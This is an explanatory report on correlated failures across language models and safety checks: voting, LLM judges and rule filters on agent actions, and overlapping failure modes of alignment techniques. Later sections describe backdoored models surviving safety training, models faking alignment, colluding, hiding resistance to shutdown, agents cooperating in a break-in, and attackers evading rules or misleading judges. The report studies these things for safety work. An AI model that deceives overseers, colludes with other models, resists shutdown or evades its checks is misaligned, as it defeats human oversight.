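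Two models that both miss a multiple-choice question may pick the same wrong answer because there are only a few wrong options, and question writers often choose plausible ones. Models may also pick certain letters or positions more often, which would produce matching answers regardless of what they know. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore rejects one third as the chance that two wrong answers match on a four-option question, and uses a baseline that keeps each model's own tendencies among the wrong options. One of its comparisons had only 12 questions that both models missed, too few to establish whether their answers matched more often than the baseline.

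However, letter preferences do not seem to be the main cause. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that a letter preference was the largest shared pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, but this result depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Questions without answer options are a better test. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for numerical estimates of quantities that people can only guess at roughly. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high scores +1 and one ten times too low scores −1. The correlation between errors was 0.59 for single answers from two different models and 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

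The models tended to err in the same direction, which is hard to explain by the difficulty of the questions alone. Hard questions should make estimates less accurate, but with some too high and others too low. Part of the reason is that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but the correlation between models remained substantial after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main source of the correlation either. The researchers tested fairly small models and did not identify the underlying cause.

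Invented names in computer code are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), 55% of the non-existent module names came from more than one model, but only 25% of the other inventions did. The paper suggests that gaps in training data are a likely reason for the shared names.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Correlated forecasting errors are weaker evidence of shared flaws than they seem, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even independent forecasters would have correlated errors on this measure.

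This evidence suggests that multiple-choice tests exaggerate how often wrong answers match exactly. Models still share errors when they write their own answers, but the size of the effect is much less certain for long answers or whole programs, partly because researchers have no agreed way to decide when two long answers contain the same mistake.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Choosing a model from another family lowers the correlation between errors, but may barely change how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from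 different families. Yet both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs. With another kind of probe, this rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%).

This follows from the formula for the joint miss rate. About half of these shared errors would have occurred even if the models had failed independently, because each model was wrong fairly often, and lowering the correlation affects only the other half. Across pairs and datasets, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team can infer very little about a particular pair from the models' families.

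Gorbett and colleagues also find some shared errors without an answer key by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For text answers on three of the datasets, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't reveal cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are probably more worrying.

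In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from how models answer unrelated questions. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts, then measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. The program uses patterns in the text to save space, so it saves more when two answers have similar phrasing and structure. Because length and the mix of characters also affect the result, they repeated the measurement with each answer's characters shuffled and removed the part of the original measurement that the shuffled versions predicted. The remainder is their diversity score.

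They then checked whether pairs with higher diversity scores gave the same wrong answer less often on ten other tests. Their baseline allowed for how often other models' wrong answers matched on each question, which should remove some of the effect of tempting options. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the average correlation between diversity and shared wrong answers was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), and it was negative on all ten tests. The effect is real but small, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs ranked. The correlation weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used stronger models to measure similarity of meaning, although some other versions of the diversity score did better.

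Using the score to choose which models vote helped a little. For each test, Tieman and Markou compared the 200 most diverse of about 500,000 possible five-model sets with equally capable sets. Under a majority vote, the diverse sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer won a majority. When at least four models had to agree, the diverse sets answered fewer questions than the comparison sets and were no more reliable on those they did answer.

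For a team that already plans to run five models, this is an easy improvement, since it needs no questions with known answers. But the comparison was with other sets of five, so it does not show that a diverse set beats the best single model. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because the 38 models, from 20 providers, differed so little.

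## When do extra versions, votes and checks improve reliability?

Extra versions and checks usually improve average reliability even when their failures are correlated, but by less than if the failures were independent. A vote protects well against mistakes that only one version makes, but poorly against mistakes that many versions share. It also rarely beats the best single version, so it is most useful when a team can't tell which version is best. A check that works in a different way often improves reliability more than another check of the same kind.

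### Twenty-seven students and one specification

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using separately written programs in safety-critical systems, including the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310. The argument for this practice relied on the assumption that the programs would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, for which 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same program.

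The program was a simple missile-defence system that read the positions of radar reflections, checked 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

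Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But their failures were far from independent. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent, but they did so on 1,255. On some inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Voting still removed about 94% of failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. The vote would have failed on about one per million if the programs had failed independently, so the actual failure rate was roughly 40 times what a designer who assumed independence would have expected.

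Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students had blamed the result on casual development methods. These critics argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that none of the critics' own experiments had tested for independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test for it and led to the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's.

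The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that if most of the programs are wrong in different ways, the system has not produced a wrong result, because the voter has no majority answer to accept. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, a program that stopped every time would be perfectly reliable. Whether stopping is acceptable depends on its consequences. A Swedish railway system ran two programs and turned its signals red when they disagreed. Stopping is safe for a train, but it would not be for an aircraft that had no other way of flying.

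### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original specification, using 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran those programs on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
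| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, if the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but a circle about as wide as the distance between the outer two would contain them.

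The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs because of this bug, and two others shared ten failures. Three programs picked at random include at least two of those 18 about 31% of the time, and the vote then fails on all 419 inputs. Otherwise the vote hardly ever fails. Voting barely reduced the risk from the bug, since a single program picked at random would have it 37.5% of the time.

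Most of the drop from 387 to 131 came instead from one unreliable program. It failed 10,469 times, which was 56% of all the failures in the experiment, and the other two programs in a group could outvote nearly all of these failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been 173. A program this unreliable has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000. A longer acceptance test would probably have achieved much of what voting did, without the need to run three programs.

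The lower count of shared failures in 2026 does not mean that coding agents fail more independently than students. About 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance involve the one very unreliable program, which makes the excess look small. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues expected about three coincidences and found 419. Voting among three programs cut average failures about 17-fold for the students but only 3-fold for the agents. However, this is weak evidence about agents in general, because there was only one specification and one dominant bug.

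Using a different agent did little to avoid the bug. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent. The bug also appeared in all three languages.

Comparing these programs to detect errors would have been more useful than having them vote. If 18 of the 48 had the circle bug, three programs picked at random would all have it less than 5% of the time. A system that stopped whenever its three programs disagreed would have given wrong answers without warning much less often than the vote did. It would also have stopped needlessly when only one program was wrong. These extra stops matter little during development, because a programmer can use each disagreement to find the bug and fix it, which is better than continuing to outvote it.

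### Voting on 224 programming problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, so their results depend much less on any single bug. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers excluded problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative, and programs that failed any of three basic tests.

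A program counted as correct only if it passed every remaining test for its problem. Reliability, averaged over problems, was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for majority votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. To judge these gains, Nogueira and colleagues divided them by the gain that independent failures would have given. For example, if voting raised reliability from 0.80 to 0.84, but would have raised it to 0.90 had failures been independent, the ratio would be 0.4.

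| How the three programs were chosen | Share of possible gain realised |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 |
| Same model | 0.27 |
| Different models | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Going from three programs to five hardly raised the share, which was 0.44 with five. The best pairing for this purpose, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, realised a share of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. In one pairing of two weak models, voting with five programs made results worse.

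The calculation treats every test for a problem as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's analysis shows that uneven difficulty alone makes programs fail together, so the shortfall from 1 is not a measure of shared training. It still measures what a team loses if it assumes that programs fail independently.

Nogueira and colleagues also read through about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same underlying mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Two programs can therefore fail different tests because of the same misunderstanding, so a team that counts only matching test failures may overestimate how different the programs are.

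None of the combinations beat the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Combining the 15 models tested on Colombian law did not beat the best of them either, and no combination of Ron and colleagues' programs could have beaten the best one, because 27 of the programs were perfect. A team with enough test cases to find the best version may therefore not need a vote, although Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, which might combine better or worse.

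### A million steps without an error

Voting can do far better on a long task made of very small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

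Their system gives each agent one move to make. The agent receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps asking for answers until one leads every other by k votes. It then passes the winning position to the next agent.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and, as a worst case, all the wrong answers are the same. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa, we get a sequence of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This is true of every such pair of sequences, and therefore:

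odds that the right answer wins = (p/(1 − p))ᵏ

If p is 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1 with a lead of one, 9,801 to 1 with a lead of two, and about 96 million to 1 with a lead of four. Each further vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. This is how it works out over a million steps:

| Required lead, k | Expected wrong steps | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | practically zero |
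| 2 | 102 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

For a task 99 times as long, a lead of five would again give 99%. In general, if δ is the acceptable chance of any error in s steps, the required lead is approximately:

k = ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step needs about k/(2p − 1) answers, or 4.1 for a lead of four. The full million-step task then takes about four times as many answers as doing every step once, but it succeeds 99% of the time instead of almost never.

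Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and required a lead of three votes. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error. Almost every step took only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text) or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding long answers hardly changed the overall error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there would have been no more than one or two such steps. There were many more when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. An overlong or badly formatted answer may therefore be a sign that other answers to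 the same step will be wrong too.

As with a majority vote, the right answer must be the most likely one at every step. Suppose that at one step the model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. Requiring a lead of four votes then gives the right answer only 16% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further. One such step is enough to make a million-step task fail. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which might help if the prompt's wording causes the mistake, but not if the model doesn't know the answer.

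Someone also has to divide the task into steps beforehand, and the system must be able to tell whether two answers match. Voting quickly becomes impractical as the steps get larger. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves in a row at 99% accuracy per move, the system would need about 23,000 attempts for each useful vote, because hardly any two attempts would match.

An ordinary program could do better on many tasks that meet these conditions. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan reliably. Sorting a million customer messages into fixed categories would be a more natural use, because it needs a language model and the answers are easy to compare. Even there, the model will probably get some messages wrong on most attempts. The method helps less with a coding agent adding discount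 codes to a shop, because the agent first has to work out the steps. In early experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had agents vote on how to divide up a multiplication of large numbers, with promising results, but they left more open-ended tasks to future work.

### Checks on what an agent is about to do

A vote chooses between several answers to the same question, while a check can stop an action that looks harmful. Yang tested five checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions. Of these, 560 should have been blocked, such as commands that would delete data or reveal passwords. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were LLM judges.

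The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% (7 of 560) that both did miss. The two judges described earlier also missed 10.5% each, but they jointly missed 5.2%, when independence predicted 1.1%. Replacing the second judge with the rules therefore cut the joint miss rate to a quarter, even though the rules missed more actions on their own than that judge did.

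To compare different combinations, Yang works out how many independent layers would have given the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. For the two judges, g is 0.105, and 0.105 raised to the power 1.32 is 0.052, so the pair is equivalent to 1.32 layers. The rules and the judge together are equivalent to 2.06 layers. All four judges together were equivalent to between 1.65 and 1.79 layers, depending on how Yang counted requests for human review. A judge from another company, DeepSeek, was about as correlated with the other judges as they were with each other.

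This number is easy to misread. Two independent checks that each miss half the dangerous actions count as two layers, but they still let a quarter of those actions through. The number can also exceed 1 when the second check adds nothing. For the earlier invented pair that missed 5% and 20% of faults, the formula gives 1.30. Yang therefore reports the number alongside the value each pair would have if its checks' misses overlapped as much as possible.

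#### Why accuracy alone did not predict added value

Yang tested whether a team choosing between two additional checks should pick the more accurate one. For every group of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that got past all three, and then added either the fourth judge or the rules. The table treats a request for human review as a miss.

| Got past three judges | Fourth judge caught | Rules caught |
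|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 17 |
| 22 | 3 | 19 |
| 25 | 6 | 22 |
| 32 | 13 | 28 |

The rules alone were about as accurate as a typical judge, but they caught almost everything that the judges had missed. Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The combined system did not improve, because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules covered. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had missed.

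To choose between candidates, a team can collect the failures that get past its current checks and test each candidate on those.

#### When a check asks for human review

The judges could also answer "review", which passes the decision to a person. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other check. If these answers count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of dangerous actions and was the most accurate judge. Its miss rate rises to an unremarkable 9.8% if they count as misses.

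The choice of whether to count requests for human review as catches changed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them always favoured GPT-5.5. For instance, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 dangerous actions that the other three judges had missed, but in eight of those cases it had asked for review. A request works as a catch if a person reads it carefully before the action runs, but not if nobody is available or the person approves nearly everything. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so reported both sets of results, as any team that compares such checks should do.

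#### How far the result extends

The 1.3% joint miss rate in Yang's experiment does not show how the system would perform under attack, because nobody was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the fixed rules can write a command that none of them matches, and could also include text in the command that misleads the judges.

The rules were also much worse on unfamiliar cases. They missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate set involving cloud accounts, databases and software deployment, compared with about 6% in the other two sets. Developers had tuned the rules on one of those two sets and added rules after seeing failures on the other. Even if it were fully independent of the judges, a layer with a 53% miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions they miss.

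The apparent independence may not hold elsewhere either. There were only seven joint misses, so the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang's formal test detected no correlation between the rules and judges, but this does not establish that they were independent. On another research team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Rules and judges that look independent at miss rates near 10% could still fail together in the rare cases that matter most.

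A measurement like Yang's can also go out of date without anyone noticing. In 50 of 112 batches sent to one judge, the provider used a different model version than Yang had requested, and usually only a log of which model had answered showed this. A team that has measured how often its checks fail together should keep such a log and repeat the measurement when the model changes.

#### An earlier case: ensembles of reward models

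Researchers had already found limits to combining similar judges when training language models. A reward model scores a model's answers during training, and the model being trained may learn to exploit its mistakes. One proposed remedy was to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the reward models shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when the reward models differed from the start of training than when they differed only in the final stage. Yang's results show a similar pattern in much newer models used as judges rather than in training.

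### What makes a check different in kind

The rules and the judges probably missed different actions because rules match text, while judges assess what an action would do. Yang compared only these two types, so support for the general principle comes partly from argument. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) makes that argument for software security, where related models may now write the code, defend it and look for weaknesses in it.

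Established standards for software verification judge independence by organisation. The people who check a system should have their own methods, management and budget. Ghanem's objection is that two companies can meet this standard while using the same model, and so share its blind spots. Ghanem would instead measure independence for each pair of builder and checker, with this ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws / checker's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere

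Suppose the reviewing model for the online shop misses 10% of the bugs that engineers planted and 30% of those that the coding agent made itself. The ratio of 3 suggests that the two models tend to miss the same bugs, while a ratio of 1 would suggest independence. This test is practical, but the planted bugs need to be about as hard to find as the agent's own. Otherwise a high ratio may only mean that the agent's remaining bugs are subtle because it has already fixed the obvious ones. Nobody has directly tested Ghanem's broader claim that models fail together across all three roles of building, defending and attacking.

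A check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement can avoid these shared blind spots, but only for the faults it covers. The table applies this to the shop.

| Check | What it compares the change with | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A second model reading the code | Its own idea of what looks right | Mistakes that both models find plausible |
| Tests with independently known answers | Past orders whose correct price is known | Cases that no test covers |
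| Random inputs that try to crash the program | Whether it keeps running | Wrong prices that cause no crash |
| Fixed rules | A list of forbidden actions | Anything that is not on the list |
| A mathematical proof | A formal specification | Errors in the specification or in the proof's assumptions |
| A reviewer with extra information | For example, the shop's written pricing policy | Anything the extra information doesn't settle |

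Tests belong in this table only if their expected answers come from somewhere other than the agent that wrote the code. If an agent wrongly thinks that the circle through three points is always the smallest circle that contains them, it will probably write tests based on the same mistake, and its code will pass them. Having someone else write the tests doesn't fully solve this. Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest that test writers may well make the same mistakes that programmers tend to make. It is safer to use answers worked out by hand or taken from real orders that an accountant has already checked.

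Proofs offer the strongest protection within their scope. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that researchers have proved matches its specification. The proof holds whether or not the code looks right to anyone, but it relies on assumptions about the hardware, the compiler that translates the code and the start-up code. For the shop, a team might prove that no combination of discount codes can make a price negative, and rely on other checks to establish which customers should get a discount.

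Extra information can help even when the checker is the same model. Yang had the DeepSeek judge assess the same actions with and without a short human-written description of each. On the unfamiliar cloud and database cases, the judge failed to stop seven of 87 dangerous actions without the description and none with it. This overstates the benefit to expect in practice, because the descriptions often named the threat. On another set of cases, the descriptions made almost no difference.

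Human reviewers also differ in kind from the model, but they can lose this advantage if they read its verdict first. They may adopt its reasoning and then tend to miss the same things it does. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the model's.

None of these checks will help if the specification is wrong. If the shop's pricing policy accidentally lets customers combine two discounts that should be separate, the code can match the policy, pass every test and come with a valid proof. Ghanem concludes that the people responsible for a system must keep authority over what it is supposed to do, even if machines check everything else. Someone who knows what the shop's discounts are for should therefore read the policy before the agent starts work.

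## Can alignment techniques and separate AIs back each other up?

The reviewer and the gate in the online shop examine what an agent has produced. Developers also try to make the agent itself safe with alignment techniques, which train or adjust an AI system to do what its developers intend. The techniques in common use probably provide little backup for one another, because most conditions that would defeat one would also defeat the others. Separate AIs can also watch each other, but this stops working if they cover for one another. Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents cooperated in a break-in in July 2026, which gives some reason to worry that they might.

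### Why developers stack imperfect techniques

No alignment technique is reliable enough to use alone. Dung and Mai quote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which found that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. They also point out that every technique depends on people who write code and on hardware that can break, so none can be arbitrarily reliable. They conclude that developers should combine several techniques instead of searching for a single dependable one.

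OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. The company first tries to train the model well, then uses monitoring and limits on access to reduce the harm if training fails. This is better than combining two training methods, because a monitor can work even when training has failed. Neither document gives a measurement of how often the layers fail together.

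In at least one experiment, several training methods failed together. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave language models a backdoor that made them misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They tried three standard remedies: training on human ratings, training on examples of good behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoor survived all three, likely because each remedy corrects behaviour that appears during training, and the misbehaviour appeared only with the trigger.

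### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai wanted to know which techniques share their weaknesses. They chose seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those ratings with ratings from another AI, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to teach a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
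- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.
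- Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. One of the seven they list is that a technique may be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that developers don't use it. Another is that AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. Models might also learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' aims, or several models might collude.

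The remaining three concern training. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing one, which would undermine any technique that relies on feedback. Finally, a model may behave well in training but generalize incorrectly to new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

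| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
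| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Dung and Mai filled in each cell by reasoning about how the technique works, and cited supporting experiments where they knew of any. For example, they concluded that collusion doesn't threaten RLHF because people provide the ratings and no small group of raters has much influence. In RLAIF, however, the AI that rates could collude with the AI that learns.

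RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' common design, in which a model first learns most of its abilities from a vast amount of text and feedback then adjusts its behaviour. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Bad generalisation is the only failure mode marked "yes" for both, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

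### What the table implies for a stack of techniques

As a numerical illustration, suppose that each of the six conditions other than cost has a 10% chance of arising, independently of the rest, and that a "yes" means certain failure. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is harsher than anything Dung and Mai claim.

| Techniques in use | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| RLHF | 41% |
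| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 41% |
| Representation engineering | 19% |
| Representation engineering and debate | 13% |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training provide no backup for RLHF here, because they fail under every condition that makes RLHF fail. Debate provides some backup for representation engineering, but there is still a 13% chance that both fail. Most of this is the 10% chance of bad generalisation, which makes both techniques fail. The other three points come from two conditions occurring together, such as early deception, which defeats representation engineering, and collusion, which defeats debate.

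These two conditions may well occur together, since a model that hides its aims from its developers has an obvious reason to cover for another model that does the same. If deception never arose without collusion, the chance that both techniques fail would return to 19%, and debate would add nothing. The table does not cover how the failure modes are related, so it cannot establish whether the pair that looks best is complementary.

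Combining alignment techniques does not make an expensive one affordable. A developer who uses debate alongside a cheap technique still has to pay for both. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed than competing companies to develop the expensive techniques.

### How far to trust the table

The table shows which failure modes the techniques share, but it doesn't measure how correlated their failures are. For example, RLHF and RLAIF both have "yes" under extreme or sudden capability, but for different reasons. People can't accurately rate work that is far beyond their own ability, so RLHF fails once models are capable enough, however slowly they get there. RLAIF fails if one generation of models is much more capable than the last, because nobody has shown that it works with a rater much weaker than the model in training. If progress is steady, RLAIF might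 keep working after RLHF has stopped, in which case the table would overstate how much the two overlap.

The choice of failure modes also makes overlap more likely to be found. Dung and Mai deliberately looked for general conditions that might affect many techniques, and left out weaknesses specific to one, such as the possibility that people in a debate are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths. However, techniques that share no listed weakness could still fail together because of something the list omits, such as a bug in shared training software.

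Some entries in the table don't match the paper's own discussion. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception or collusion by the AIs working on different parts of a task, but the table lists neither as a failure mode for it. Their concluding discussion also implies that it is vulnerable to early deception, since only debate and Scientist AI are exempted from that danger. Counting both would give iterated amplification four failure modes instead of two, only one fewer than RLHF. It would then no longer be one of the two techniques with the fewest failure modes, alongside Scientist AI, and having so few is the main reason Dung and Mai give for pursuing it.

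There are smaller mismatches too. The text lists extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks it as unclear. Both the text and the table list bad generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering, but the concluding discussion lists only deception. If the discussion were right, debate and representation engineering would have no weakness in common, and the 13% in the example above would fall to about 4%.

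Other entries rest on evidence from idealised conditions. Dung and Mai judge that debate avoids early deception largely on the basis of mathematical results in which honest debaters can win even against much stronger opponents. They call it an open question whether debate works in practice, and they describe the whole analysis as exploratory. Its most reliable finding is probably the overlap among the three techniques that need few extra resources, because those techniques share a training process. To measure that overlap, researchers would have to give models known faults, apply each technique separately, and count the faults that none of them removes.

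### Keeping another training method in reserve

Dung and Mai also propose keeping some alignment methods in reserve. For example, current training might or might not make AIs resist being shut down. If this resistance became a serious problem, developers could switch to a method that makes it less likely, such as training POST agents. Elliott Thornley and colleagues designed these agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they would have no reason to resist.

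Falling back from one whole way of building AI to another has an advantage over stacking, because the methods don't have to be compatible. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering fit into the way companies train models now. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its aims in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new kind of training. A developer might never be able to combine Scientist AI with RLHF, but could still switch from one to the other.

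Switching methods would be slow and expensive, though, since it could mean training a new model from scratch. Someone would also have to notice that the current method has failed. Resistance to shutdown might be easy to notice in a careless model, but a deceptive model would hide it until it was likely to succeed. A reserve method therefore protects best against problems that appear early and openly, and someone has to fund its development while the current method still seems to work.

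### The proposal that separate AIs check one another

Several techniques in the table already use one AI to judge or oppose another. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, made a broader case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, included "AI checks and balances" among the reasons for optimism in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022). Their reasoning is roughly this:

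1. Developers can use many AI systems in place of one, with different training, information and jobs.
2. These systems can find dangerous flaws in each other's work that people would miss.
3. People can confirm a flaw once a system has pointed it out.
4. A harmful plan will succeed only if every system that could expose it stays silent.
5. Developers can arrange matters so that at least one of them speaks up.

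The conclusion is that people could safely use very capable systems without trusting any one of them. This is the old idea of building a reliable machine from unreliable parts, applied to honesty.

The first premise is already true, since companies run large numbers of agents with different tasks. The second is true of many flaws, but models from different developers share many mistakes, and a checker can't report a flaw it doesn't recognise. The third depends on judging work being easier than doing it, so the proposal can fail in the same way as RLHF and debate. The third premise also matters because ten checkers will raise more false alarms than one, and someone has to work out which objections are sound, perhaps in a field where the AIs know far more than any person.

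The fourth premise makes the proposal attractive. If ten checkers would each let a harmful plan through 70% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would do so less than 3% of the time. Even rather unreliable checkers could then provide good protection, as long as they don't all let the plan through for the same reason.

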